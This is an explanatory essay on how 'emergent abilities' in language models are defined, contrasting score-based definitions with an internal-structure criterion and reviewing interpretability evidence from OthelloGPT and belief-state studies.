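# Defining emergence in language models by internal structure

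## What does it mean to say that an ability "emerged"?

In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a whole behaves in ways that are hard to work out from its parts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives ant colonies and market prices as examples. Around 2022, researchers who study large language models began to use the word more narrowly, for an ability that small models lack and large models have. Their evidence was usually a graph in which the score on some test stays flat and then rises sharply as models get larger. A definition based only on task scores is a *behavioural definition* of emergence. Other researchers prefer an *internal criterion*, a condition that the network's own workings must meet for an ability to count as emergent. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) would reserve the word for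 good performance that comes with new, coarser representations inside the network.

The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Understanding how requires knowing roughly what a language model is made of.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights* or parameters. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that much of the early evidence comes from, has 175 billion. The model takes in text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

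Training starts from random weights. A program runs a stretch of text through the model and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. This number, the *loss*, is 0 if the model was certain of the right token and grows as the probability shrinks. A procedure called backpropagation then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way. It repeats this over billions of tokens or more. Programmers specify how the network learns but, as CSET stresses, never how it should produce a given result, so they don't write a rule for addition into it.

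Weights stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has its own long list of activations, which each layer updates in turn. *Attention heads* do part of this updating by moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a score for each earlier token, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds information from those tokens to the current token's activations in those proportions. After "the keys to the cabinet", for instance, a head might carry forward the information that "keys" is plural to the point where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Other layers transform each token's activations separately. A *circuit* is a set of components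 that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Developers also save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. Researchers can use these to repeat a test, or inspect the same attention head, at many points in one model's training.

### Probes, ablation and patching

To test whether a model keeps track of singular and plural, a researcher can run a few thousand sentences through it, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier to tell from the activations alone whether the subject was plural. This classifier is called a *probe*. If it does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

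A probe can find information that the model does not use. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) lists this as the basic weakness of probing. It adds that a powerful probe may work out the property itself or memorise the labels, so that its success reflects the probe more than the model. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

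*Mutual information* gives an exact meaning to the idea that one thing "contains information" about another. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Take a fair coin X and a copy Y that always shows the same face. Only two pairs ever occur, heads with heads and tails with tails, each with probability 1/2. If the coins had nothing to do with each other, each of those pairs would have probability 1/4. The ratio is therefore 2, its base-2 logarithm is 1, and the average over the two pairs is 1 bit: a look at the copy settles one yes-or-no question about the coin. Two unconnected coins share 0 bits. A copy that shows the wrong face one time in ten shares about 0.53. The measure is symmetrical, since the coin tells exactly as much about the copy as the copy does about the coin, and so it cannot by itself reveal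 which of them depends on the other. Probes have the same limitation.

To find out what a component does, researchers have to interfere with it. In *ablation*, they remove or disable a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measure what the model can no longer do. In *activation patching*, they take an internal value from one run and insert it into another. For example, they might store a model's activations on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and overwrite one activation partway through with the stored one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the later layers use the information in that activation. Researchers can also patch between checkpoints, inserting a component from late in training into an early copy of the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)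 distinguish methods that only describe a model from methods that intervene on it, and reserve causal claims for methods that intervene. They note that a probe can become part of an intervention when researchers use the direction it has found to alter the model's activations.

### The definition of 2022

The best-known definition of emergence uses none of these methods. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. They expect scores to stay near chance until models reach some threshold of scale and to be well above chance after that, so that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. CSET points out that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both.

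Three-digit addition is the usual example of an emergent ability. Researchers give the model a few solved sums in the prompt, then an unsolved one, without changing its weights. Improvement that comes from material in the prompt is called *in-context learning*. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get the sum right less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion gets it right 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion 80% of the time.

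Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. The choice of 13 billion is a little odd, because the success rate on three-digit problems at that size is only 8%. Most of the rise comes between 13 billion and 175 billion, a thirteenfold increase in size. The model family has no models between those sizes, so we don't know how steep the curve would look with more of them.

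Word in Context, another case on their list, shows how hard it can be to predict when an ability will appear. The task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in the one-shot setting, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so more scale had been enough.

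Emergent abilities were surprising because the loss falls smoothly, along curves known as scaling laws, as developers add parameters, data and computation over many orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where daily temperatures fluctuate but seasonal averages are predictable. A single task is likewise a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can be harder to predict than the loss.

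### The objection from scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that the chance of getting a single token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0,

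which rises smoothly with N. If an answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is about p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five digits, with one token per digit, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
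|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column falls in a straight line. The right-hand column looks like emergence, and a test of a hundred sums would normally give a score of zero for its first entry. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the approximation only has to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

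They then tested this on real outputs from the GPT-3 family, for four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Exact-match scores on longer answers jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that would need correcting. With many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the reported cases came, two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

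Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact match might disguise steady improvement as emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found the loss falling in small models whose scores had not yet moved. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, which weakens this objection. The grade flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the others. Jumps by Google's LaMDA models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced that grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth. CSET, however, observes that a model that can almost do a task is often no more useful than one that can't do it at all, and that the smooth scores came only after the jumps were known.

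The dispute was still open in 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* presented Wei and colleagues' definition and described the suddenness as contested. Scoring clearly produces some of the jumps, but it may not produce all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer also starts to rise, and the Brier score to fall, once the training loss drops below a certain level.

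### Jumps between models and jumps within a run

Much of this argument confuses differences between models with changes in a single model during training. Each point in the graphs of Wei and colleagues is a separate model, trained from its own random starting weights, so the graphs don't show any one network learning to add. A jump within a training run happens in a single network, and researchers can see it by testing the network's checkpoints in order. Ganguli and colleagues mention the difference only in a footnote, where they remark that similar behaviour in the training of individual models on algorithmic tasks is already called *grokking*. The term refers to generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data.

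An ability can jump during training without jumping across model sizes, and the reverse is also possible. If models of every size learn a skill abruptly halfway through training, the finished models all have it, and a graph of score against size is flat. Something like this happens with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They form abruptly in models of many sizes. If instead every model improves gradually during training, but the developers train only a small model and a huge one, the graph across sizes will show a jump even though no model improved abruptly.

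Comparisons between models also reflect differences other than size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Their suggested reasons include better data and a different way of encoding digits. Results also vary by chance between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. The results fell into two clusters, even when measured with a continuous error score. If each size is trained only once, a jump between neighbouring sizes may mean only that one run landed in the better cluster.

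Plotting scores against loss, as in the 2024 work on tipping points, brings the two questions closer together, because a small model late in its training can have the same loss as a large one early on. They remain separate questions because a threshold in loss is still a fact about scores, and the networks on either side of it may have little in common.

### What a score curve leaves out

Two networks could both get every three-digit sum right, one by in effect memorising a table of the 810,000 possible pairs and the other by adding column by column and carrying. Their scores would be identical, but only the second network has anything a person would describe as a method. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that models with the same inputs and outputs can use radically different computations, some robust and some brittle shortcuts. Testing four-digit sums might expose the table,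 but a larger table would pass that test too, and the researcher would still have to guess the method from the score.

The shape of a performance curve is not enough to tell whether a new mechanism has formed. A carrying circuit could form slowly and gradually replace guesswork, so that the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly. The smooth curves of Schaeffer and colleagues are compatible with that. A score can also jump without a new mechanism, because one that has existed since early in training could become more reliable. If its accuracy on each digit rose steadily from 50% to 90%, exact match on five-digit answers would jump from 3% to 59%.

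Better output measures only partly close the gap. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same moment, and takes this as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. The shared timing makes a scoring artefact unlikely. But word length and vocabulary are properties of the text a model produces, so they don't show what was reorganised inside the network.

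Changing a model's activations could give better evidence about how it adds. The units column carries a one in 128 + 345 but not in 123 + 345. Suppose a probe finds an activation that tracks the carry, and a researcher copies it from the first sum into the second. If the model then answers 478 instead of 468, with the tens digit one too high, that would be strong evidence of a carrying step, which a memorised table does not have. If the same patch did nothing at a checkpoint from before the rise in accuracy, the researcher could also conclude that the step was new. Outside researchers could not run this test on GPT-3 because OpenAI offered it only through an interface that returns outputs and not activations, so the public evidence for GPT-3's addition, the most cited example of an emergent ability, consists of scores.

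## What does the complex-systems definition of 2025 require?

Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's ability emergent only if the model succeeds at the task and new coarse-grained variables that account for the success have formed inside it. Someone who knew the values of those variables could then explain or predict what the model does without looking at individual weights and activations. The definition does not require a jump in the score.

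The paper first appeared as a preprint in June 2025. According to Mitchell's list of publications, the journal version is in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, volume 384, issue 2320, from 2026. In their introduction to the issue, which is about world models, Safron, Levin and Klimaj ask whether AI systems model the world in anything like the way living things do, or owe their abilities mainly to surface statistics. An internal criterion for emergence is one way to make that question more precise.

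### Coarse-graining and screening off

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. A complete description would list the position and velocity of each one, but an engineer can predict how hard the air pushes on a piston from only the amount of air, its temperature and its volume. An enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same three values, and the push is practically the same for all of them. A *coarse-graining* maps many detailed states onto fewer, larger ones, and a *macro variable* is a quantity that this mapping computes from the detailed state, such as temperature. A macro variable *screens off* the detail when knowing the detail as well would not improve the prediction.

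A system with only four states is enough to see how this works. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, so it sometimes stays where it is. From state 4 it never moves. Now put states 1, 2 and 3 into a group A, and state 4 into a group B. From state 1, the chance that the next state is in A is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. It is also 1 from state 2 and from state 3, and it is 0 from state 4. Someone who knows only the group can therefore predict the next group exactly as well as someone who knows the state:

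p(next group | group, state) = p(next group | group).

Most groupings don't have this property. Suppose the groups were C = {1,2} and D = {3,4} instead.

| Current state | Group | Chance that the next state is in A | Alternative group | Chance that the next state is in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | C | 2/3 |
| 2 | A | 1 | C | 2/3 |
| 3 | A | 1 | D | 2/3 |
| 4 | B | 0 | D | 0 |

D combines a state that leads to C two times out of three with a state that never does. Someone who knows only that the system is in D would predict better if they learned which of the two states it is in, so D does not screen off the state.

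Screening off is easy to achieve if nothing else is required. If we put all four states into a single group, the prediction that the system will stay in that group is always right but uninformative. A useful macro variable also has to separate outcomes that somebody cares about. Krakauer and colleagues meet this requirement by tying the variables to the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

What one is trying to predict also matters. If states 1, 2 and 3 followed one another in a fixed cycle, A and B would still predict the next group perfectly, but predicting the next state would require knowing the exact current state. Similarly, a variable inside a language model might predict whether the model's answer will be right but not how it will be worded.

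The carrying network from the discussion of addition illustrates the requirement. In both 128 + 345 and 129 + 347, the units column carries a one and the tens digits are 2 and 4. The network's activations will differ between the two sums because the units digits differ. If the carrying step works as it should, those differences affect the tens digit of the answer only through the carry, so that digit is 7 both times. Once the carry and the two tens digits are known, nothing else about the network's state helps predict that digit. A memorised table has no such variable, and predicting its answers would require the table itself. A real network would probably fit this pattern only approximately, and the dispute over whether the definition is testable is partly about how much influence from other details to allow.

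### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues describe five conditions that help identify emergence: scaling, criticality, compression, novel bases and generalisation. They reserve the term "emergence" for cases that meet one or more of these conditions. On the most natural reading, emergence requires at least coarse-grained variables that screen off detail, and the five conditions are ways to recognise and measure those variables.

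*Scaling* is how a property changes with the size of a system. An animal's metabolic rate, for example, rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its body mass. A regular law like this suggests that large systems work much like small ones. A break in the law is a sign of emergence if it comes from a reorganisation of the system. The smooth scaling laws for language models' loss are therefore not a sign of emergence by themselves. The paper cites one possible case of emergence, an experiment in which a model's loss dropped sharply as it acquired an internal syntactic structure.

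*Criticality* concerns systems near a phase transition, where a small change in one quantity reorganises the whole system. When water cools below 0 °C, its molecules lock into a crystal, and the solid needs a different description from the liquid. Researchers often compare jumps in benchmark scores to such transitions. Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison, partly because a different metric can turn a jump into a smooth rise, which makes it unclear whether abilities have distinct phases at all. They also point out that temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to a huge body of interdependent text, a huge set of interdependent parameters, or both. Results from BIG-Bench support this second point. A PaLM model beat a much larger GPT-3 model on some tasks, which would be hard to explain if the number of parameters acted like a temperature.

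*Compression* means encoding information with fewer numbers, for instance by removing redundancy or giving common patterns short codes. It is relevant to emergence if the network has found a coarse model of the regularities in its data, and the evidence is strongest when the network works directly on that model. A forecaster who reasons about fronts and pressure systems is using a coarse description to predict, whereas a weather service that compresses its measurements for storage and unpacks them all before each forecast is only saving disk space. The paper's example from language modelling is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed a representation of the board, although the paper describes the evidence that it uses this representation as weak.

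A *basis* is a small set of elements that combine to reproduce a much larger set. A screen makes millions of colours by mixing red, green and blue light, so three numbers can replace a catalogue of millions of entries. A basis differs from ordinary data compression because its elements mean something separately and can combine in new ways. The paper treats *manifolds* as a related case. These are spaces that look flat up close, as the surface of the Earth does. High-dimensional data often lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. If a camera circles a statue, each photograph contains millions of pixel values, but one number, the camera's angle, determines them all.

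Krakauer and colleagues say that researchers know relatively little about whether language models contain such structures. One of the examples they find more compelling comes from Guth, Ménard and colleagues, who found regular, aligned features across the layers of image-processing networks.

*Generalisation* means success in situations that differ qualitatively from anything in a system's training. Coarse variables can help because they leave out details that change between situations. For example, a child who has learned to carry can add numbers longer than any she has seen. The paper's biological example is the brain's spatial maps, groups of neurons that represent places but also process non-spatial information.

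Learning theory has exact measures of generalisation, but they cover only part of the generalisation that the paper describes. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, for example, is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If three points in a plane are not in a row, a straight line can separate them however they are divided into two classes. No set of four points allows this, so the dimension of straight lines is 3. A class with a low dimension has less room to fit its training examples by chance, so success on a large training set is good evidence of success on new examples from the same source. But people often have to cope with environments radically different from those they learned in, and the theory gives no such assurance there.

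A more practical obstacle with language models is that outsiders usually don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell whether a test problem is new. Several abilities that researchers called emergent later turned out to lack generality and robustness. Krakauer and colleagues accept some contrary evidence, such as the finding that models trained on text can continue the numerical output of a dynamical system without further training.

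### A jump is neither necessary nor sufficient

Only two of the five conditions, criticality and a break in scaling, involve sudden change. A network could meet the definition by gradually building a compressed representation throughout training, with a score that rises as gradually. The paper discusses the OthelloGPT result as possible emergence even though that result did not depend on scale.

An abrupt improvement can also happen without emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the case of an internal program that doesn't work until its last part, such as a final control loop, is in place. Suppose a fifty-line program for sorting a list produces nothing until the last line is written. Its test score stays at zero for forty-nine lines and then goes to 100%. The last line is no different in kind from the others, and adding it doesn't make a simpler description of the program available.

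The behavioural definition and this internal criterion can therefore give different results. A carrying circuit that formed slowly would count as emergent only under the internal criterion. If performance jumped between two model sizes because the larger model had room to memorise a table of sums, that would meet only the behavioural definition.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

In a well-known kind of computer simulation, each bird follows a few rules: keep clear of the nearest birds, fly in roughly the same direction as they do, and stay near the group. The rules contain nothing about flocks, but a flock forms, and a few numbers, such as its position and heading, describe it fairly well. This illustrates what Krakauer and colleagues call *knowledge-out* emergence, in which simple parts produce structure that nobody supplied. In *knowledge-in* emergence, a system takes in a great deal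 of structure from outside. Language models are an example, because they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who already knew grammar, arithmetic and geography.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. Anyone can read the simulated birds' rules and confirm that the flock is not among them, so its appearance on the screen is already informative. When a language model does something impressive, the structure behind it might already have been in the training text. If extensive training has in effect programmed a behaviour into the system, the paper says, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent." In the extreme case, a network would have an internal variable for every variable in the outside world, and would neither have nor need a coarse-grained model. The table of 810,000 sums is a small example of this. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behaviour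 is not sufficient evidence for knowledge-in systems, and that researchers also have to find out what the behaviour corresponds to inside the system.

How surprising an ability is also depends on how much of it was already in the training text. The paper considers the possibilities that language is a more or less complete and compressed description of the world, that it mirrors an inner language of thought, and that it acts as a programming language that a model learns without supervision. There is no definitive evidence for any of these. Each, if true, would weaken the case for emergence, because the text would leave less for the network to discover.

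This argument is strongest against claims that rest on surprise. It is weaker as an argument about mechanism, because training on the same text can produce very different networks. A network trained on many solved sums could memorise a table of answers or learn a circuit for carrying, and even a textbook's explanation of carrying doesn't specify how a network should represent the carry in its activations. The word "programmed" is therefore a little misleading. This is consistent with the paper's position that knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties. The heavier burden of proof is to show which kind of network training has produced.

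### The verdict on language models

Krakauer and colleagues divide the claims about language models into three types and judge the evidence for all of them incomplete. One type is based on sharp improvements as models or their training data grow, and another on abilities that nobody specifically trained the model to have. Both rest on the assumptions that the ability is new and general, that it does not come from memorised text or some other shortcut, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody could have expected it given the data and the size of the model. Krakauer and colleagues think nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

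The remaining type of claim is that a model trained to predict the next token has formed an internal model of the world. The paper calls this the most provocative type, but stresses the difficulty of recovering an accurate world model from such a system, because success at predicting the next token is a fragile measure of whether the system has one.

When only scores are available, as with GPT-3's addition, we don't know what formed inside the network, so the case for emergence is incomplete, but emergence has not been ruled out. According to the 2025 paper, there is also no theory yet of which tasks a model can master just by growing and which need a qualitative change in its internal structure. Without one, the internal criterion can be used to classify an ability after somebody has examined the network, but not to predict which ability will appear next.

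### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

An ability that met all five conditions would only be an *emergent capability* in the paper's terms. *Emergent intelligence* is more demanding and means using coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by seeing an analogy and making a small change. Krakauer and colleagues' favourite example is the inverse-square law, by which doubling the distance reduces an effect to a quarter. The law appears in gravity, electrostatics, acoustics and electromagnetism, so a physicist who understands it in one field needs to learn little more to use it in another. They call this doing "more with less", and contrast it with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding parts.

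They also emphasise how easily people can pass ideas on. In one experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that represented which set currently applied. In people, a spoken explanation could produce the pattern within minutes. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of emergence through instruction in a language model. A fair test would have to compare activation patterns, since an instruction in a prompt also changes a model's activations immediately, without changing its weights.

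*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, March 2026) objects that this standard would exclude most of what people do. Kilov agrees that analogy is powerful but argues that people are surprisingly bad at it. He cites a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak in which participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, because a large force would set off the mines. They were then asked how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without a hint that the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution in one experiment, and between 35% and 43% did in another. With an explicit hint to use the story, all of the participants solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% reached a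 full or partial solution in another.

In the other study, by Novick and Holyoak in 1991, college students learned to work out how many plants to buy for a garden by finding a least common multiple. They then tried problems with the same structure about arranging the members of a band and packaging cookies. Kilov reports that only 50–68% succeeded, even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers in the two problems corresponded.

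He argues that expertise is narrow too. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. He thinks experts usually seem flexible because they have met so many variations that few situations are really new to them, so they do "more with more". He argues that if such people count as intelligent, then to be consistent we must also call a system of millions of specialised modules, which he calls an archipelago of experts, generally intelligent, even if the modules share no unifying principles.

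The tumour study supports Kilov less clearly than it first seems to. Participants rarely noticed the analogy without help, but most could use it after a brief hint, which is the kind of low-effort transfer that Krakauer and colleagues admire. The study of least common multiples is better evidence for Kilov because many students failed despite detailed hints. He accepts that the inverse-square law and similar unifications are examples of emergent intelligence. He and Krakauer's group disagree partly about how common such examples are and partly about whether "intelligence" should describe what a system can do or how it does it.

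None of this undermines the definition of emergent capability. One of Kilov's specialised modules might contain a compact mechanism that screens off its details, or a very large table. Kilov describes current language models as vast assemblages of specialised patterns and heuristics. This is also a claim about their internal structure, and it needs internal evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

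Higher test scores won't provide that evidence, even on tests of unfamiliar problems. People can solve every interactive environment in ARC-AGI-3, but the best AI model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Any improvement since then could come from a few widely applicable ideas or from a much larger number of specialised strategies. Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that runs a model through the test, which is outside the network.

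## Do language models form compact internal models of what they describe?

The evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for is easiest to get from small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers know exactly what produced such data, so they can work out in advance what a compact internal model would contain. They still have to show that the network uses such a model, and that the model is simpler than a long list of special cases.

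### OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, and the network learned to predict the next one. Nothing in its input described the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained a second copy without the games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. The second copy's error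 rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

The position on the board is a macro variable of the list of moves. Many orders of play lead to the same position, and someone who knows the position and whose turn it is doesn't need the order to predict which moves are legal. A compact internal model would therefore need only 64 variables, one per square, with three possible values each.

Li and colleagues looked for these variables with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. A more flexible probe misclassified 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% in an untrained network. But a flexible probe might be computing part of the position rather than reading it from the activations.

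Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%. These labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout and represent it in similar ways.

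### Does the network use the board?

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the flexible probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler edit, adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer.

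| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, position reachable in play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, position unreachable in play | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The unreachable positions are especially informative because they cannot have appeared in the network's training data. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained linear probes again and also reported near-perfect edits.

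Given these results, Krakauer and colleagues are too harsh in calling the causal evidence weak. If changing one square in the representation reliably produces legal Othello moves for the new board, the representation affects the output as an internal model of the board should.

The edits show that the network can use its board representation, but not that it always needs to. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, even when they required only the squares that make the moves legal. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the network may use several methods in parallel. The board representation would then influence the answer without screening off everything else in the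 network.

### A compact board from many small rules

Krakauer and colleagues also mention a claim that OthelloGPT's internal model is a large "bag of heuristics". This is a more serious problem for the idea that the model is compact.

Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the Othello network in 2024 found a neuron that responds when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". This rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three layers could identify about three quarters of them very accurately. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many independent rules of this kind,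 although they could not rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm.

A person would use one rule for the whole board, looking outwards from the new disc in every direction and turning over any trapped discs. People can also update the board one move at a time, which OthelloGPT cannot do. As Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need about 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and it has eight. A large collection of local rules may therefore be a sensible solution for this type of network.

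The variables that describe the board in OthelloGPT are compact, but the procedure that computes them seems not to be. OthelloGPT is therefore a good candidate for emergence if the internal criterion requires only that compact variables exist and account for the behaviour, but a poor one if the mechanism must be compact too. The network is still far from a lookup table, since a few thousand local rules cover vastly more games than anyone could list.

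### The smallest sufficient summary of the past

For some random processes, the most compact summary of the past can be derived exactly. In a *hidden Markov process*, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move, and an observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that repeats three steps, emitting 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts partway through has to work out which step comes next.

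The observer's *belief state* is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, given the tokens so far. The term doesn't imply that a network with such a list has beliefs in the human sense. If η is the current list, the new list after token x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the chance of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

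Suppose that all three steps are equally likely at first and the observer sees a 0. The "emit 0" step always produces a 0, the "emit 1" step never does, and the random step does half the time. The three possibilities therefore have weights 1/3, 0 and 1/6, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The next step is then "emit 1" with probability 2/3 and "emit 0" with probability 1/3.

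| Tokens seen | Next step is "emit 0" | Next step is "emit 1" | Next step is random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it, so an observer who treated them as the same would predict badly later on. Two pasts with the same belief state lead to identical predictions about the entire future, so once the belief state is known, the rest of the past doesn't improve the predictions. If the description of the hidden process is as small as possible, no coarser summary of the past would be enough.

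Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a less regular process with three hidden states. The belief states for this process form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle. The network had 64 activations per token at each layer. A linear map from the last layer's activations to the belief states reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of the data they had not used to fit it. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The pattern formed gradually during training, so it is also an example of new internal structure appearing without a jump.

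Another process emitted two random bits, then a third bit that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction, but the network represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations correlated strongly with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less with differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full representation was spread over several layers rather than contained in any one.

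These results are good evidence that the summary exists inside the network, but they don't show that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network has a circuit for updating belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm attention heads could use to do the updating. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to pairs of interacting agents and includes a causal role for the representations in its hypothesis. The case that a network uses its internal summary remains stronger for OthelloGPT.

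### How many dimensions does the summary take up?

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested compactness directly. They ran five independent processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, with no sign in the data that it had five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately.

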